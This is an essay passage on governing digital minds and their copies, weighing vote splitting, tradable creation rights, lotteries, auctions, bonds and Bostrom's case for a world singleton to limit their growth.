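Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, described a "Copy or Vote Paradox". He imagined an AI that claimed the right to procreate, which the US Supreme Court had called "one of the basic civil rights of man" when it struck down Oklahoma's sterilisation law. The AI's copies then asked for representation in Congress and eventually for the vote. Calo thought that granting both rights would overwhelm the system of government, and asked which one we should take away. Bostrom and Shulman similarly argue that once someone can mass-produce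 minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds.

Giving every copy a vote wrongs the other voters, who lose an election because Ruth could afford to make more supporters, but it does not wrong the copies. A waiting period would make it fairer to the other voters. In *Ideas wanted*, one participant suggested withholding votes until copies had diverged from the original. Another compared this to having children, who may learn their parents' values but cannot vote for 18 years.

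A test of divergence would be easy to cheat, since Ruth could give each copy a different favourite colour but the same politics. A fixed waiting period is harder to cheat, but lawmakers would have to decide whether to measure it in calendar time or in the time the copy experiences. A copy running at a thousand times normal speed would experience 18 years in less than a calendar week, and 18 calendar years would be 18,000 years to her. A patient lineage whose copies could support themselves would also lose little by waiting.

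### A thousandth of a vote

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who duplicates herself might have to share her voting power with the duplicates. Roger Dearnaley proposes a version of this for emulations in *3. Uploading*. The state would count the original biological human as one vote. That person's emulation would inherit the vote, and all later copies would have to share it. Ruth and her 999 copies would then have one vote between them, and her candidate would still lose by 500. On election day this is hardly unfair to the copies, because they agree about the candidate and remember deciding to share.

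Splitting Ruth's vote among her copies is much less fair forty years later. Suppose one copy, who now calls herself Judith, moved to another city, became a teacher and turned against the party Ruth supported. She pays the same taxes and obeys the same laws as Omar, who never copied himself, but he has a thousand times her voting power. Judith remembers agreeing to be copied, but humans do not usually lose most of their vote for life because of one decision made decades ago.

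If the law divides one vote equally among the whole lineage, Judith's share shrinks whenever another copy makes more copies, even if she has not spoken to that copy for decades. It would be fairer for each mind to divide only her own share. Judith would then keep her thousandth of a vote, and further copying would reduce only the shares of the minds who chose to copy themselves and of their descendants.

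Vote splitting would also leave most emulations almost powerless if, as Hanson expects, employers mostly copy a small number of people. Ten billion emulations copied from fifty humans would have fifty votes among them, so they could not stop human voters from abolishing their protections against deletion.

A legislature could try to help Judith by letting each copy's share grow to a full vote over forty years. But Ruth's lineage would then have a thousand votes, and the lineages most eager to copy themselves would still come to dominate elections, only later. Vote splitting protects other voters only while it denies copies like Judith an equal say. It also doesn't work for a million minds that a company designs from scratch, because they have no original whose vote they could share.

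### Closing the electoral roll

Another option is to freeze the electorate, so that only people who exist on a certain date can ever vote. This would wrong everyone who comes later. Bradley and Saad argue that Emma, the emulation in their story, has much the same interest in taking part in politics as a human adult. Yet she has no say over the laws and economic arrangements she lives under, and her makers do not let her develop political opinions in case these annoy customers.

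Human children born after the cutoff date would have no vote either. The state could exempt them, but that would favour them over emulations with the same moral status. Emulations already on the electoral roll might never age, so the founding generation could govern for centuries.

A milder option would be to freeze each group's share of voting power. For example, humans and digital minds could each elect one chamber of a legislature, with both chambers needing to approve new laws. The US Senate already gives California and Wyoming two seats each, although California has more than sixty times as many people. Separate chambers would let digital minds take part in politics and protect humans from being outvoted. In elections for the digital chamber, however, Ruth's thousand copies would still compete with minds who had made no copies.

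Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that copies made through illegal mass replication might get less political power than similar minds created lawfully. If the law allowed Ruth ten copies and denied votes to the other 989, her candidate would lose by 490. The copies without votes would suffer for what their maker did, much as children born outside marriage once lost inheritances because of their parents' conduct.

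One participant in *Ideas wanted* would punish Ruth instead, by transferring all her legal rights to the illegal copy. Another objected that an emulation may not care whether she ends up as the original or the copy. Bostrom and Shulman likewise note that personal punishment may not deter minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a group. Cancelling the extra votes works better because it removes the reason for making the copies. Banning a copy from voting for twenty years, say, would defeat most plots to win an election without excluding the copy for life. But this rule only works alongside a limit on copying.

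### How many people is that?

All of these rules assume that officials can tell where one mind ends and another begins. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, point out that "one person, one vote" assumes people are separate and easy to count. They argue, following the philosopher John Rawls, that an AI could be a person if it had a sense of justice and its own idea of a good life, even if it felt nothing. They do not think any current system qualifies. But a future one might split into any number of duplicates and later merge them, and they see no clear answer to how many people it would contain.

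Suppose a digital mind runs as one program in the morning, a thousand while the polls are open, and one again at night. If officials count programs at noon, it gets a thousand votes. They could count only programs that have run separately for a year, but that would give the mind a reason to stay split for exactly a year. Even if officials could count minds correctly, one vote each might be the wrong rule. For an emulation running at ten times human speed, a four-year term feels like forty years, so perhaps she has more at stake in each election. Yet giving her ten votes would let rich minds gain influence by buying faster hardware.

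Vote splitting works better than the other rules when minds merge. If minds divide their share when they split and add their shares together when they merge, the total never changes, and nobody has to decide how many people there are. The difficulty is deciding how large a share an artificial mind should start with.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think it would be wrong to deny that such beings are people merely because they would complicate our politics. They also reject extending human rights to them unchanged. They ask whether humans and artificial persons should share a constitution or live as two separate peoples, and whether individuals could choose to move from one people to the other. Separate constitutions would keep copies out of human elections, but the digital state would still have to decide how to count copies, and the two states would have to agree on how to divide land and energy.

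The writer Zack Davis thinks Bostrom and Shulman's proposals apply human institutions to beings they do not suit. He imagines a political campaign that trains AIs to argue with voters online. The candidate loses, but the AIs keep posting. Davis thinks asking whether they have a right to free speech misses the point, because they were trained to need to post just as humans evolved to need air. Silencing them might feel to them like suffocation. He thinks the mistake was to create minds that wanted something nobody else wanted.

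This is a good objection to considering only what rights artificial minds should have. If a company designs a million minds that care only about electing one candidate, dividing up their votes afterward is too late. The objection is much weaker for Judith, who wants a say in government for the same reasons as any human. Dearnaley, too, expects emulations to resent being second-class citizens just as humans would. Davis's argument is a stronger case for limiting which minds people may design than for limiting how many copies Ruth may make.

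### Limit the copies or change the rules?

The harm to basic income is a weak reason to limit the number of minds. If people who copy themselves have to support the copies from their own basic income, the copies take nothing from other recipients. Some copies might then have too little to live on, but the state could require their makers to provide for them, for instance by posting a bond.

A basic income detached from headcount, like a guaranteed share of resources for humans, would last only as long as the majority respected it. Shulman and Bostrom note that democratic principles would entitle a huge majority of digital minds to control welfare payments and the system of property rights. To keep the arrangement in place, the state would therefore also need to address how copying affects voting.

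They suggest that one way to protect humans might be to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to keep those protections. This might work, and the minds might sincerely approve. But it would still mean creating voters to get a political result, as Ruth did for her candidate, though on a larger scale and for a better cause. A state that allowed this would need somebody to decide which causes justified it.

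Other rights are easier to extend to everyone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. Giving Judith the right to sue does not weaken Ruth's. These rights would make a reduced vote easier to bear, but they would not give Judith a say in the laws that define them. The paper also warns that some rights could help digital people take power by legitimate means.

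Voting therefore gives a better reason to limit copying, but mainly to limit its speed. If digital minds started at one million and grew by 2% a year, they would take about 450 years to reach eight billion. At that rate, each could get a full vote after a reasonable wait, and no one could win next month's election by renting computers to run copies. Limiting only the number of new voters would not achieve both goals, because if copying stayed unrestricted, minds without votes could soon outnumber those with them. A separate limit on copies per person would stop one lineage from filling the electorate. Digital minds might still become the majority eventually, but if they came from many different people and had lived their own lives, their election victories would resemble ordinary demographic change much more than the case of Ruth's 999 copies.

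## How could the right to create minds be shared out fairly?

A government that limited the number of digital minds would also have to decide who could create the permitted ones. It could give everybody the same allowance, hold a lottery, sell the rights, or let anyone who can provide for a mind create one. Economists worked out much of this for human births in the last century, but their schemes rely on children being expensive and parents eventually dying, neither of which has to be true of digital minds.

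### Boulding's birth licences

In 1964 the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed a market in licences to have children. Every girl approaching adulthood would receive a certificate for about 2.2 children, or whatever number kept the population steady, divided into units of a tenth of a child. A woman would need ten units for each birth and could buy, inherit or be given more. *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements* (de la Croix and Gosseries, 2006) quotes his admission that the idea mostly amused people. Boulding was serious about it because the state would fix only the total and let women decide among themselves who had the children.

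He also expected the market to reduce inequality. The rich would buy licences from "the poor, the nuns, the maiden aunts" and spend their money on large families, while the poor would have fewer children and more money.

This prediction fails for copies made for profit. A child costs its parents money for many years, but Ruth's copy can earn from her first day. In the worked example, wages are $10,000 a year under a cap of 100 million minds. Whoever holds the right to make a copy, and keeps what the copy earns above its $1,000 upkeep, gets $9,000 a year. At a 4% return, that income is worth $225,000. A rich lineage that bought the right for less would become richer and could spend the profit on another right.

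### Who gains when people can trade the rights?

De la Croix and Gosseries examined the common worry that a market like Boulding's would hurt the poor. In their model, adults earn either low or high wages and care about their own spending, how many children they have, and the children's chances of becoming skilled. Raising a child takes a fixed fraction of a parent's time, which costs a well-paid parent more in lost wages, so the poor have more children than the rich. The government then gives every adult the same number of tradable rights.

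The price of rights determines whether the rich or the poor buy them. When rights are cheap, the poor still want more children than their allowance covers, so they buy from the rich, which widens the income gap. When rights are expensive, they take a larger share of a poor parent's budget than a rich parent's. The poor then have fewer children than the rich, and money flows to them, as Boulding imagined. Since a strict limit makes rights expensive, the poor are more likely to end up paying the rich under a mild limit.

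To see which case was more likely, they fitted the model to 158 countries, treating each country like a household. The average was 1.38 children per adult. A target of 1.2 gave a price of about 21 in the model's units, while a target of 1 gave about 56. Trade narrows the gap only when the price is above roughly 45. Under both targets, poor countries gained more overall than rich ones because their birth rates fell the most, which left people more time to work. But the model measures these gains only in income, so a couple who wanted a third child and could not afford the right would count as better off.

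A copy takes up none of Ruth's time. If the model is changed so that children take no time to raise, the rich buy rights whatever the price, and money always goes to the poor. Omar could sell his rights and live more comfortably, but he would be giving up influence, because the buyers would gain members and with them more votes or more weight in the economy.

In *A Critique of Negotiable Reproductive Rights as a Population Control Measure*, Gadoury-Sansfaçon (2025) argues from a feminist perspective that tradable rights would reinforce economic and social injustice and introduce a eugenic element. The worry about eugenics is more serious for digital minds than for children. Most couples who bought a right would have whatever child they conceived, whereas a company that paid $225,000 for one would use it on the most profitable mind it could find.

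### What does a copy inherit?

Boulding's 2.2 children per woman would hold a human population roughly steady because each child has two parents, who both eventually die, whereas a copied mind has only one original, who may never die.

A law that allows Ruth ten copies is therefore much less strict than it sounds. If each copy may also make ten, her lineage can add a hundred members in the second generation and ten billion in the tenth. With any allowance above one, a lineage can grow exponentially. An allowance of exactly one still lets every lineage add a member per generation. If a million lineages, each starting with one original, added a copy a month, their total membership would reach eight billion in about 670 years.

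An allowance below one would stop growth altogether in the end, and Boulding's tenths show how it could work. Suppose every mind, original or copy, starts with nine tenths of a right and can trade fractions with others. A million originals can make 900,000 copies, who can make 810,000 more, and so on. If *q* is the fraction each mind receives, the population can grow to at most

1 + *q* + *q*<sup>2</sup> + *q*<sup>3</sup> + … = 1 / (1 − *q*)

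times its original size, which is ten times when *q* is 0.9 and a hundred times when it is 0.99. Every mind receives the same share at birth, and the government sets the ceiling by choosing the fraction. The drawback is that the rights eventually run out. After that, nobody can create a mind until another one dies.

Alternatively, copies could share their maker's allowance, much as they would share a vote under vote splitting. If Ruth starts with ten rights, her lineage can never have more than eleven members. But if she uses all ten herself, her copies start with none. Judith, the copy who became a teacher and lost touch with the others, would have to buy a right before she could create a digital child, while Omar would still have all ten of his. A mind that a company designed from scratch would have no parent to share with and might get nothing.

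The state could soften this by letting some copies leave their lineage each year with a new allowance, and tying the number of such copies to economic growth. Judith would have a good case for being one of them, but so would many others. The state would then face the original problem on a smaller scale, because it would need a fair way to choose among them.

The date of the first allocation matters too. De la Croix and Gosseries also simulated *grandfathering*, in which countries receive rights in proportion to their existing birth rates. This raised the gains of poor countries by about half, because they have more births. Among digital minds, grandfathering would reward whoever had copied most before the law, most likely the early lineages that Hanson expects to fill nearly every job. It would also start a race to copy before the law took effect. Pollution regulators prevent such races by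 using figures from a year before anybody proposed the scheme. A limit on copying would need the same precaution even if it gave every mind an equal share, because lineages could make extra copies to claim extra shares.

### One in, one out

The simplest way to hold a population steady is to allow a new mind only when an old one ends. But digital minds might rarely end, leaving few places for new ones. If one mind in 10,000 ended each year in a population of 100 million, 10,000 places would open annually, and if everybody wanted one copy, the last in the queue would wait 10,000 years.

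Owners could get places sooner by deleting minds. Shulman and Bostrom already expect economic pressure to erase obsolete minds frequently, and this rule would add to it by making each old mind's place worth up to $225,000 to somebody else. The law could cancel a place if the owner deleted a mind to free that place. An owner might then persuade the mind to delete itself, and a mind selected for compliance might agree.

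It isn't clear when a digital mind has ended. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asks what counts as death for a being that can branch into several copies and be restored from a stored file. Caviola and Saad say digital minds are hard to count partly because they can merge, move between machines, and have dormant copies that run now and then. If storing a mind frees its permit, a company can run a thousand minds in turn on one permit. If it doesn't, stored minds may hold unused permits for centuries.

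A government could avoid some of these puzzles by rationing running time. One right might allow one mind to run at human speed for a year, or ten minds to run at a tenth of that speed. This would also close a loophole in any limit on the number of minds, which will not keep pay up if firms can run the permitted minds faster. In the example, 100 million minds running at a hundred times human speed could do the work of ten billion, and the pay for a year of experienced work would fall to $1,000, the cost of the hardware for that year.

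But if running time is rationed, a digital mind needs rights to that time to survive. Before anybody traded the remaining rights, each existing mind would need enough for its own life, which it could not sell or lose to a creditor.

### Lotteries and auctions

Suppose the government lets the population of 100 million grow by 1% a year, which creates a million places for new minds in the first year. If it gives out the right to fill them by lottery, each mind has a 1% chance of winning each year. After 70 years the population will have doubled, yet about half the original minds will have won nothing and some will have won several times. A queue would be fairer. If minds went to the back after receiving a place and new minds joined behind the originals, every original would have received one place by then.

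A lottery can keep rich lineages from buying up the rights to create minds, provided that winners cannot sell them. An employer could still get around the ban on sales by paying a winner to make a copy who would work for it. It is harder to keep lineages that began copying early from having an advantage. If each mind gets a ticket, a lineage of a thousand copies gets a thousand tickets, while someone who has never been copied gets one. If tickets go to lineages instead, a mind may have to share its ticket with copies it no longer knows.

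In an auction, places go to the highest bidders. De la Croix and Gosseries note that the effect on rich and poor would depend largely on how the regulator spent the money. If the government rented out all 100 million places in the example, profit-seeking bidders would offer nearly the full $9,000 a year for each, or $900 billion in total. Sharing the money equally would bring every mind's income back up to about $10,000. Giving everybody an equal tradable share at the start would have a similar result. If the government spent the money on something else, the minds would be left with only enough to cover their upkeep.

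The terms on which a copy starts life matter as much as who gets the right to make one. Suppose Ruth borrows $225,000 to buy a right, and her copy has to repay the loan. Interest at 4% takes $9,000 of the copy's $10,000 yearly wage. That leaves $1,000, just enough for upkeep, even though the limit has kept wages at ten times that amount. For new minds to benefit from a limit, the law would have to stop makers from passing the price of the right on to them. Companies would then have little reason to bid, and the price would fall to whatever people will pay for a descendant with their own money.

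A market would at least help with unauthorised copies. Heer, who revised Boulding's scheme in 1975, suggested that the government buy licences to offset unlicensed births. A state that discovered Ruth's illegal eleventh copy could let the copy live, buy a right to cover it so that the total stayed the same, and charge Ruth for it. De la Croix and Gosseries likewise insist that children should not bear the fines.

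### A bond for each new mind

None of these schemes ensures that anybody provides for the new mind. For their imagined reactor that produces babies, Shulman and Bostrom suggested quotas or, alternatively, a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. For a mind that costs $1,000 a year to run, the calculation is

bond = upkeep / real return = $1,000 / 0.04 = $25,000.

At a 4% return after inflation, $25,000 pays $1,000 a year indefinitely. A copy with such a bond could lose every client and still keep her machine. She would start much better off than the copies in Hanson's account who begin life in debt. A bond would also enforce the duty of support that *Ten arguments* says makers owe.

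The population would then depend on wealth, with no fixed limit. Ten billion bonds would cost $250 trillion, which in the worked example is the entire value of the land and other fixed resources at a 4% return. A population of ten billion would therefore have to own all of these resources.

A bond might not raise wages. Because the bond already covers her upkeep, a copy could give her whole wage to the investor who put up the $25,000. At a wage of $1,000, the investor would earn 4%, as much as on any other investment. Investors would therefore keep paying for copies until wages fell to $1,000, the same level as under free copying, though the bond would make the copies more secure.

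This changes if the bond has to be a gift and the copy keeps her wage. Investors would lose interest, and the people still creating copies would be those who want descendants for their own sake. A mind who saved all of a $10,000 wage could afford a bond after about two and a half years, but at a wage of $1,000 she would need nearly eighteen years. Population growth would slow as wages fell, and every mind would have her wage as well as her upkeep.

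All this depends on the 4% return and on upkeep staying at $1,000. If upkeep rises every year, the bond has to equal upkeep divided by the difference between the return and upkeep's growth rate.

| Real return | Yearly rise in upkeep | Bond needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | $25,000 |
| 2% | None | $50,000 |
| 4% | 2% | $50,000 |
| 4% | 3% | $100,000 |
| 4% | 4% or more | No amount is enough |

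If returns fell to 2% after Ruth's copy received her $25,000, she could keep spending $1,000 a year for 35 years before the money ran out. Unlike a human pensioner, she could also run at half speed and live on $500 a year indefinitely.

The bonds could lower investment returns and raise the cost of upkeep. Billions of minds looking for safe investments would bid up the price of land and shares, and their guaranteed incomes could let them pay more for chips and energy. Confiscation is a greater danger. Bostrom and Shulman observe that if wars, revolutions and expropriations happened at their usual intervals, but on digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of upheavals in a normal human lifespan. A single confiscation could leave every mind that relied on a bond without support.

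Insurance would cost less than bonds. If one copy in fifty needed permanent support, a one-off premium of about $500 per copy would cover the expected cost. But copies of the same lawyer are likely to lose their jobs together when somebody trains a better one. An insurer facing a million claims in the same week would probably fail.

### Rich lineages and would-be parents

Bonds favour the rich even more obviously than auctions do. A lineage worth $1 trillion could pay for 40 million bonds, while a mind with no savings could not pay for one. The government could charge more for each further copy, but if every copy started again at the lowest price, Ruth could avoid the higher charges by asking her newest copy to make the next. Counting all the copies in a lineage together would prevent this, but the government would then charge Judith more because of what her distant relatives had done.

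Humans who want one child would fare worse. If a human needs $40,000 a year, the bond for a baby would be $1 million. The government could ask human parents to guarantee support only until adulthood, but under the same rule a copy would need no bond, because she is an adult on her first day.

It would be better to let each human and each digital mind create a first descendant without a bond. A human couple could then have two children without a bond, and each digital lineage could still grow, though not exponentially. If a mind also had to wait twenty years before using its exemption, exemptions would add only one member to each lineage every twenty years. A public safety net could support that many newcomers if they lost their jobs. The wait would have to be measured in calendar time so that fast minds could not shorten it.

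### Comparing the schemes

The table assumes that the law limits speed as well as numbers, and that a scheme stands alone unless the entry says otherwise.

| Scheme | Holds income above subsistence? | Treats humans and digital minds alike? | Resists early or rich lineages? | Allows a few descendants? | Protects the new mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota above one, new for every copy | No | Formally, but only digital minds can use it quickly | No, the fastest copiers win | Yes | No |
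| Quota shared with copies | Yes | Only if later minds get one too | Rich ones, but not early ones | Often not for later copies | No |
| One in, one out | Yes | Formally, but few digital minds die | No | Rarely | No, it rewards deletion |
| Lottery | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a lineage shares one ticket | By luck, or in turn with a queue | No |
| Auction | Yes, if copies need not repay the price | Formally | No | Only for those who can pay | No |
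| Equal tradable rights | Yes, if each new mind gets less than one and need not repay the price | Yes | Partly, since the rich have to pay the others | Yes, while rights are affordable | No |
| Bond, as a gift | Yes, while returns hold up | Only with an exemption for human parents | No | Only with an exemption or savings | Yes |

The schemes in the table have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. Each mind could have one descendant after twenty years without paying for a right or a bond. The government could issue a fixed number of further rights, share them equally, let people trade them, and require a gift bond for every mind created under them. Ruth could then have a descendant without being rich, while a wealthy lineage that wanted thousands would have to buy the rights from other people and provide for each new member.

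The free descendants would still add to the population, so the government would have to issue fewer tradable rights as they arrived. Rich lineages would also gradually buy up the remaining tradable rights. A cap on how many rights a lineage could hold would slow them down, but it would restrict Judith along with the relatives she has left behind. That unfairness would be hard to avoid entirely as long as copies can both inherit their maker's plans and become people of their own.

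## Would the limits have to be worldwide and permanent?

Some limits on copying would work in a single country. A limit meant to keep wages up, or to stop the fastest copiers from taking over, would have to apply to almost everyone able to run digital minds. Something will always have to restrain the growth in their numbers, because resources cannot keep pace with exponential growth, but this does not mean that any particular law should be permanent.

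### Bostrom's argument for a single world power

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom supposes, without claiming to know, that competition, left alone, would favour minds that have given up play, friendship or even consciousness. If it would, he thinks societies have only two remedies. They could stop such minds from arising, or they could change the conditions under which minds multiply so that the minds worth having do best.

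Bostrom thinks the first remedy would fail. Engineers could probably eliminate copying errors by checking each copy against the original before running it, but a faithful copy of Ruth can still become a different sort of person by learning, by enhancing her abilities, or by combining rented modules in a way nobody has tried. To prevent that, a society would have to ban experiments of almost every kind, and Bostrom considers such a static world undesirable in itself. Even a ban would come too late, because some people alive today would happily make as many copies as they could and give up their leisure to do it. He sees no way to remove them from the population that is both practical and ethical.

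That leaves the second remedy, in which governments use taxes, subsidies and laws to influence which minds can afford to multiply. Governments would only have to stop the more efficient minds from taking over the resources that the others live on. The more efficient minds could still exist, and many of them would be useful, as other species are useful to humans.

But a single country could not keep this up. Its policies would make it less productive than a rival that maximized output, so the rival would grow faster and eventually displace it. Selection would then act among countries instead of among the minds inside one. A government that foresaw this might abandon its policies before any rival threatened it. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, his term for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. A singleton could produce less than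 its maximum without being displaced, because it would have no outside competitors.

Bostrom's argument is about which kinds of mind flourish, but its last step also applies to the number of minds. A country that limits copying gives up some of the output and growth that a country without a limit would have.

### One mind in a thousand

Suppose the world has 100 million digital minds, and every country but one holds its numbers constant. That country has 100,000 minds, 0.1% of the total, and lets them double every year. After ten years it has 102 million, slightly more than all the others combined, and after twenty years it has 99.9% of the total. If the others grew by 1% a year, it would overtake them less than two months later.

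Something similar happened to hunter-gatherers. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (Assadi, 2025) notes that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they replaced. But farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and nearly everybody ended up with a way of life that most people would probably not have chosen.

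### When does faster growth win?

The exempt country needs resources for all those minds. Suppose it has a thousandth of the world's land and other fixed resources, and its borders are closed. In the worked example of free copying, a worldwide cap of 100 million minds keeps wages at $10,000. If the exempt country lifts its cap, its population grows 100-fold, to ten million, in less than seven years, and then stops growing because wages have fallen to the $1,000 cost of upkeep. The country would then have 9% of the world's digital minds but only 1% of its output, so it is unlikely to be able to conquer the rest of the world.

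The exempt minds therefore take over only if they can get resources from outside, for example by buying them. Land in the exempt country would earn ten times as much as the same land elsewhere, because a hundred times as many minds would be working with it. Investors from that country could outbid anybody for land abroad if they were allowed to copy minds freely there. Landowners in other countries would also have a strong reason to press their governments to lift the cap.

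Trade could undo the limit without any land changing hands. A digital lawyer can work for a client anywhere. If firms in the capped countries could hire minds running in the exempt country, copying there would continue until wages fell to $1,000 everywhere. In the example, that happens at ten billion minds, if the exempt country can house the machines to run them. A national limit therefore cannot protect wages unless the country also stops its firms from buying such work abroad.

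Space is the largest source of new resources. Bostrom and Shulman expect that a society with access to space could quickly dwarf those without it, eventually leaving them powerless in a conflict. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A country that captured one millionth of the sun's output would have a thousand times as much energy as the whole planet receives from the sun.

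Good defences might protect slow-growing societies even then. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where people could keep hunting and gathering because farmers did not yet have the ships to reach them. Some futurists think the distances in space would favour defenders in the same way. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the researcher Joe Carlsmith is surprised by how confident they are. Even a strong defence protects only what a society already holds, so faster-growing neighbours could still take everything unclaimed.

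A society could also grow as fast as its rivals for now and adopt a limit once it was safe to do so. Carlsmith discusses a general version of this idea, the "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds that agents with good values can do whatever their competitors do and then use the resources they gain differently. He thinks it may fail against minds that value growth for its own sake, which he calls "locusts". They might burn most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner, and nobody who wanted to use the first galaxy would do the same. A treaty would not help either, because the locusts would have nothing to gain from slowing down. Waiting could also weaken a society's support for a limit, because after a century of growing as fast as possible, it would consist largely of the minds most eager to copy themselves.

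How far a limit has to reach depends on its purpose. A country can protect its elections by itself, since copies made abroad cannot vote in them, and it can decline to pay a basic income to foreigners. It can protect wages only if it also restricts trade. A national law against creating miserable minds would protect minds in that country, but cruel makers could move their work abroad. Bostrom's argument for a worldwide power applies most fully to the danger that faster-growing rivals will take over, which depends on whether they can get new resources.

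### How little a world power would have to do

Bostrom (2005) says in *What is a Singleton?* that a singleton would have the power to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its territory, such as taxation and the allocation of land. It could be a democratic world republic or a dictatorship, but it need not be a world government. It could also be a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and was otherwise almost undetectable in daily life.

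The loosest arrangement he describes is a moral code whose followers give one another preferential treatment. Lineages that kept to a limit on copying could, for instance, refuse to trade with any lineage that broke it. Once enough lineages had joined, one that stayed out would lose more than it could earn from extra copies. This could work against an exempt country that had to sell its minds' labour abroad or import its computers, but it would do little against one with its own mines and chip factories.

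While chips remain hard to make, a treaty among the few countries that control their production might be enough to limit the number of digital minds worldwide. Forethought points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan host essential or nearly essential parts of the chip industry, and that new factories and chip-making machines take a long time to build. It suggests that countries could agree to make only a certain number of chips, or build only a certain number of power stations, each year.

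The members would have to catch cheats quickly. Forethought expects the United States and China to find restraint easier if each can see what the other is doing and respond in kind. How quickly they must respond depends on how fast minds can multiply. A cheat that starts with one in every thousand minds and doubles its numbers every year will have about four in a thousand after two years. If it doubles them every month, the members would have to respond well before two years had passed.

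Assadi describes several ways to make promises more believable. Countries could hand over large sums in advance and lose them if they cheated. They could also build what Bostrom and Shulman call "treaty bots", AIs that rivals construct together to enforce an agreement. But rivals might hide flaws in the shared software. In a 2015 contest, entrants hid flaws in innocent-looking code for an imaginary nuclear inspection. The winning program could identify an object as a warhead even if it held only a tiny amount of nuclear material, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Shulman thinks tightly coordinated groups of related emulations might make global agreements easier, though he also thinks such groups could override human values.

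People disagree about how likely this is. Bostrom thought in 2005 that a singleton would probably form eventually, because humans have organised themselves into ever larger units, from bands to nation states. *The Time of Perils* (2025) argues that several prominent theories of international relations also predict a world system of governance, if humanity avoids extinction. This system could consist of shared institutions and norms, without a world state.

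Assadi is less confident, and multiplies three probabilities to get a minimum chance that competition will decide the future. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that no world government forms, a 60% chance that strong treaties fail too if none does, and a 60% chance that defenders have no lasting advantage if the treaties fail. They should then see at least a 25% chance that competition will take the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen, assuming nothing else could prevent it.

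Space settlement would make any of these arrangements harder to maintain. A colony 100 light years away would wait at least 200 years for Earth to answer a question. Bostrom suggests giving every coloniser a fundamental desire to obey the basic laws and to pass that desire on to its descendants, or putting off distant settlement until somebody knows how to do this. Whoever chose that desire would shape the values of nearly all future minds, which is a much greater power than limiting their numbers.

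### Growth cannot continue for ever

Even space could not support the 10<sup>43</sup>-fold increase that Barnett calculated for 10,000 years of growth at 1% a year. In that time, ships leaving Earth in every direction at the speed of light would reach only part of our own galaxy. The volume within their reach is proportional to the cube of the time they have travelled:

*V* ∝ *t*<sup>3</sup>, so *V* grows each year by a fraction of about 3 / *t*.

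The reachable volume grows by 3% a year after 100 years of expansion, by 1% after 300 years and by 0.03% after 10,000 years. A population growing steadily at 1% a year would therefore grow faster than its territory after the first 300 years, even if every region of space were equally rich in resources. Smaller minds would only postpone the problem. Even if each mind needed a millionth of the resources, the population would use up the saving in about 1,400 years.

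Growth therefore has to slow almost to nothing, whether by law or by other means. People might choose to stop copying, but growth would restart if even one lineage in a thousand were willing to continue.

Scarcity and rising prices can limit the number of minds without anyone's consent, but they usually stop growth only once incomes have fallen to subsistence. Prices could stop it sooner if the people who owned all the resources did not want more minds. For example, if a million people owned all the land and preferred empty parks to rental income, they could stay rich and few for as long as everybody respected their property. But an owner who rented out her park would get richer than the others and could gradually buy theirs.

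Keeping property secure everywhere for 10,000 years also requires an enforcer about as powerful and long-lived as a limit on copying would need, so relying on prices does not avoid the problem of a permanent world power. It also means that landowners, instead of voters, decide how many minds can exist. Unlike scarcity, a law can stop growth while most minds are still comfortable.

### Should the law itself be permanent?

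The people who write the first limit might not know whether digital minds enjoy life at subsistence, or whether adding good lives makes the world better. If both are true, a permanent cap could prevent billions of good lives.

Whoever set the limits would probably also be in a hurry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI could force many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, and illustrates this by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. On that timeline, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Bostrom and Shulman want societies to regulate the reproduction of digital minds, but they warn against making too many specific permanent choices early. They are especially wary of changes that could remove the will to reverse them. A limit enforced by minds that could never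 want to repeal it would be such a change.

Hanson's objection is stagnation. He thinks that human culture drifts for lack of competition, and Assadi reports his related worry that a world government would deteriorate. Organisms, software, legal systems and firms all seem to decay with age, and a world government would have no rivals to keep it working well. Bostrom agrees that rivals are useful, because when one country stagnates today, others may overtake it, take in its emigrants, pass on their inventions, or show its people that a better life is possible. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to do this, though Bostrom suggests that a good one might deliberately maintain a variety of societies.

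In his blog post *Earth*, Hanson accepts that his descendants will go on competing and that evolution will change their values as needed. Someone who shares that attitude has little reason to want a lasting limit. For everyone else, stagnation is a better objection to a single world power than to a limit on numbers, because a hundred million digital minds could run many competing firms, cities and laboratories, and only the office that enforced the limit would have no competitor.

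That office might be the greatest danger, because it would need the power to inspect computers everywhere. Caplan, quoted by Assadi, argues that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its leaders could protect themselves by avoiding all change. Digital minds would make such a regime more durable. Bostrom and Shulman observe that exact copies of committed enforcers could uphold minority rights or a tyranny forever. Bostrom's 2004 paper ends by conceding that a singleton might reduce some risks but make permanent worldwide oppression more likely.

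Still, a serious argument for permanence is that a government can loosen a limit whenever it likes but cannot easily tighten it again, because the minds created in the meantime would have a claim to go on living and perhaps to vote. If a limit lapsed for a year and the number of minds doubled every month, there would be 4,096 times as many by the end. Investors who expected the lapse could stockpile computers and start millions of copies on the first day.

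### Between a permanent cap and no limit

A constitution could require, for example, that population growth not lower wages, and let officials set the permitted growth rate. In the worked example, with technology unchanged, the population could then double whenever the supply of resources doubled. If resources grew in proportion to the reachable volume of space, the same rule could stay in force for thousands of years while the permitted rate fell from 3% to 0.03%.

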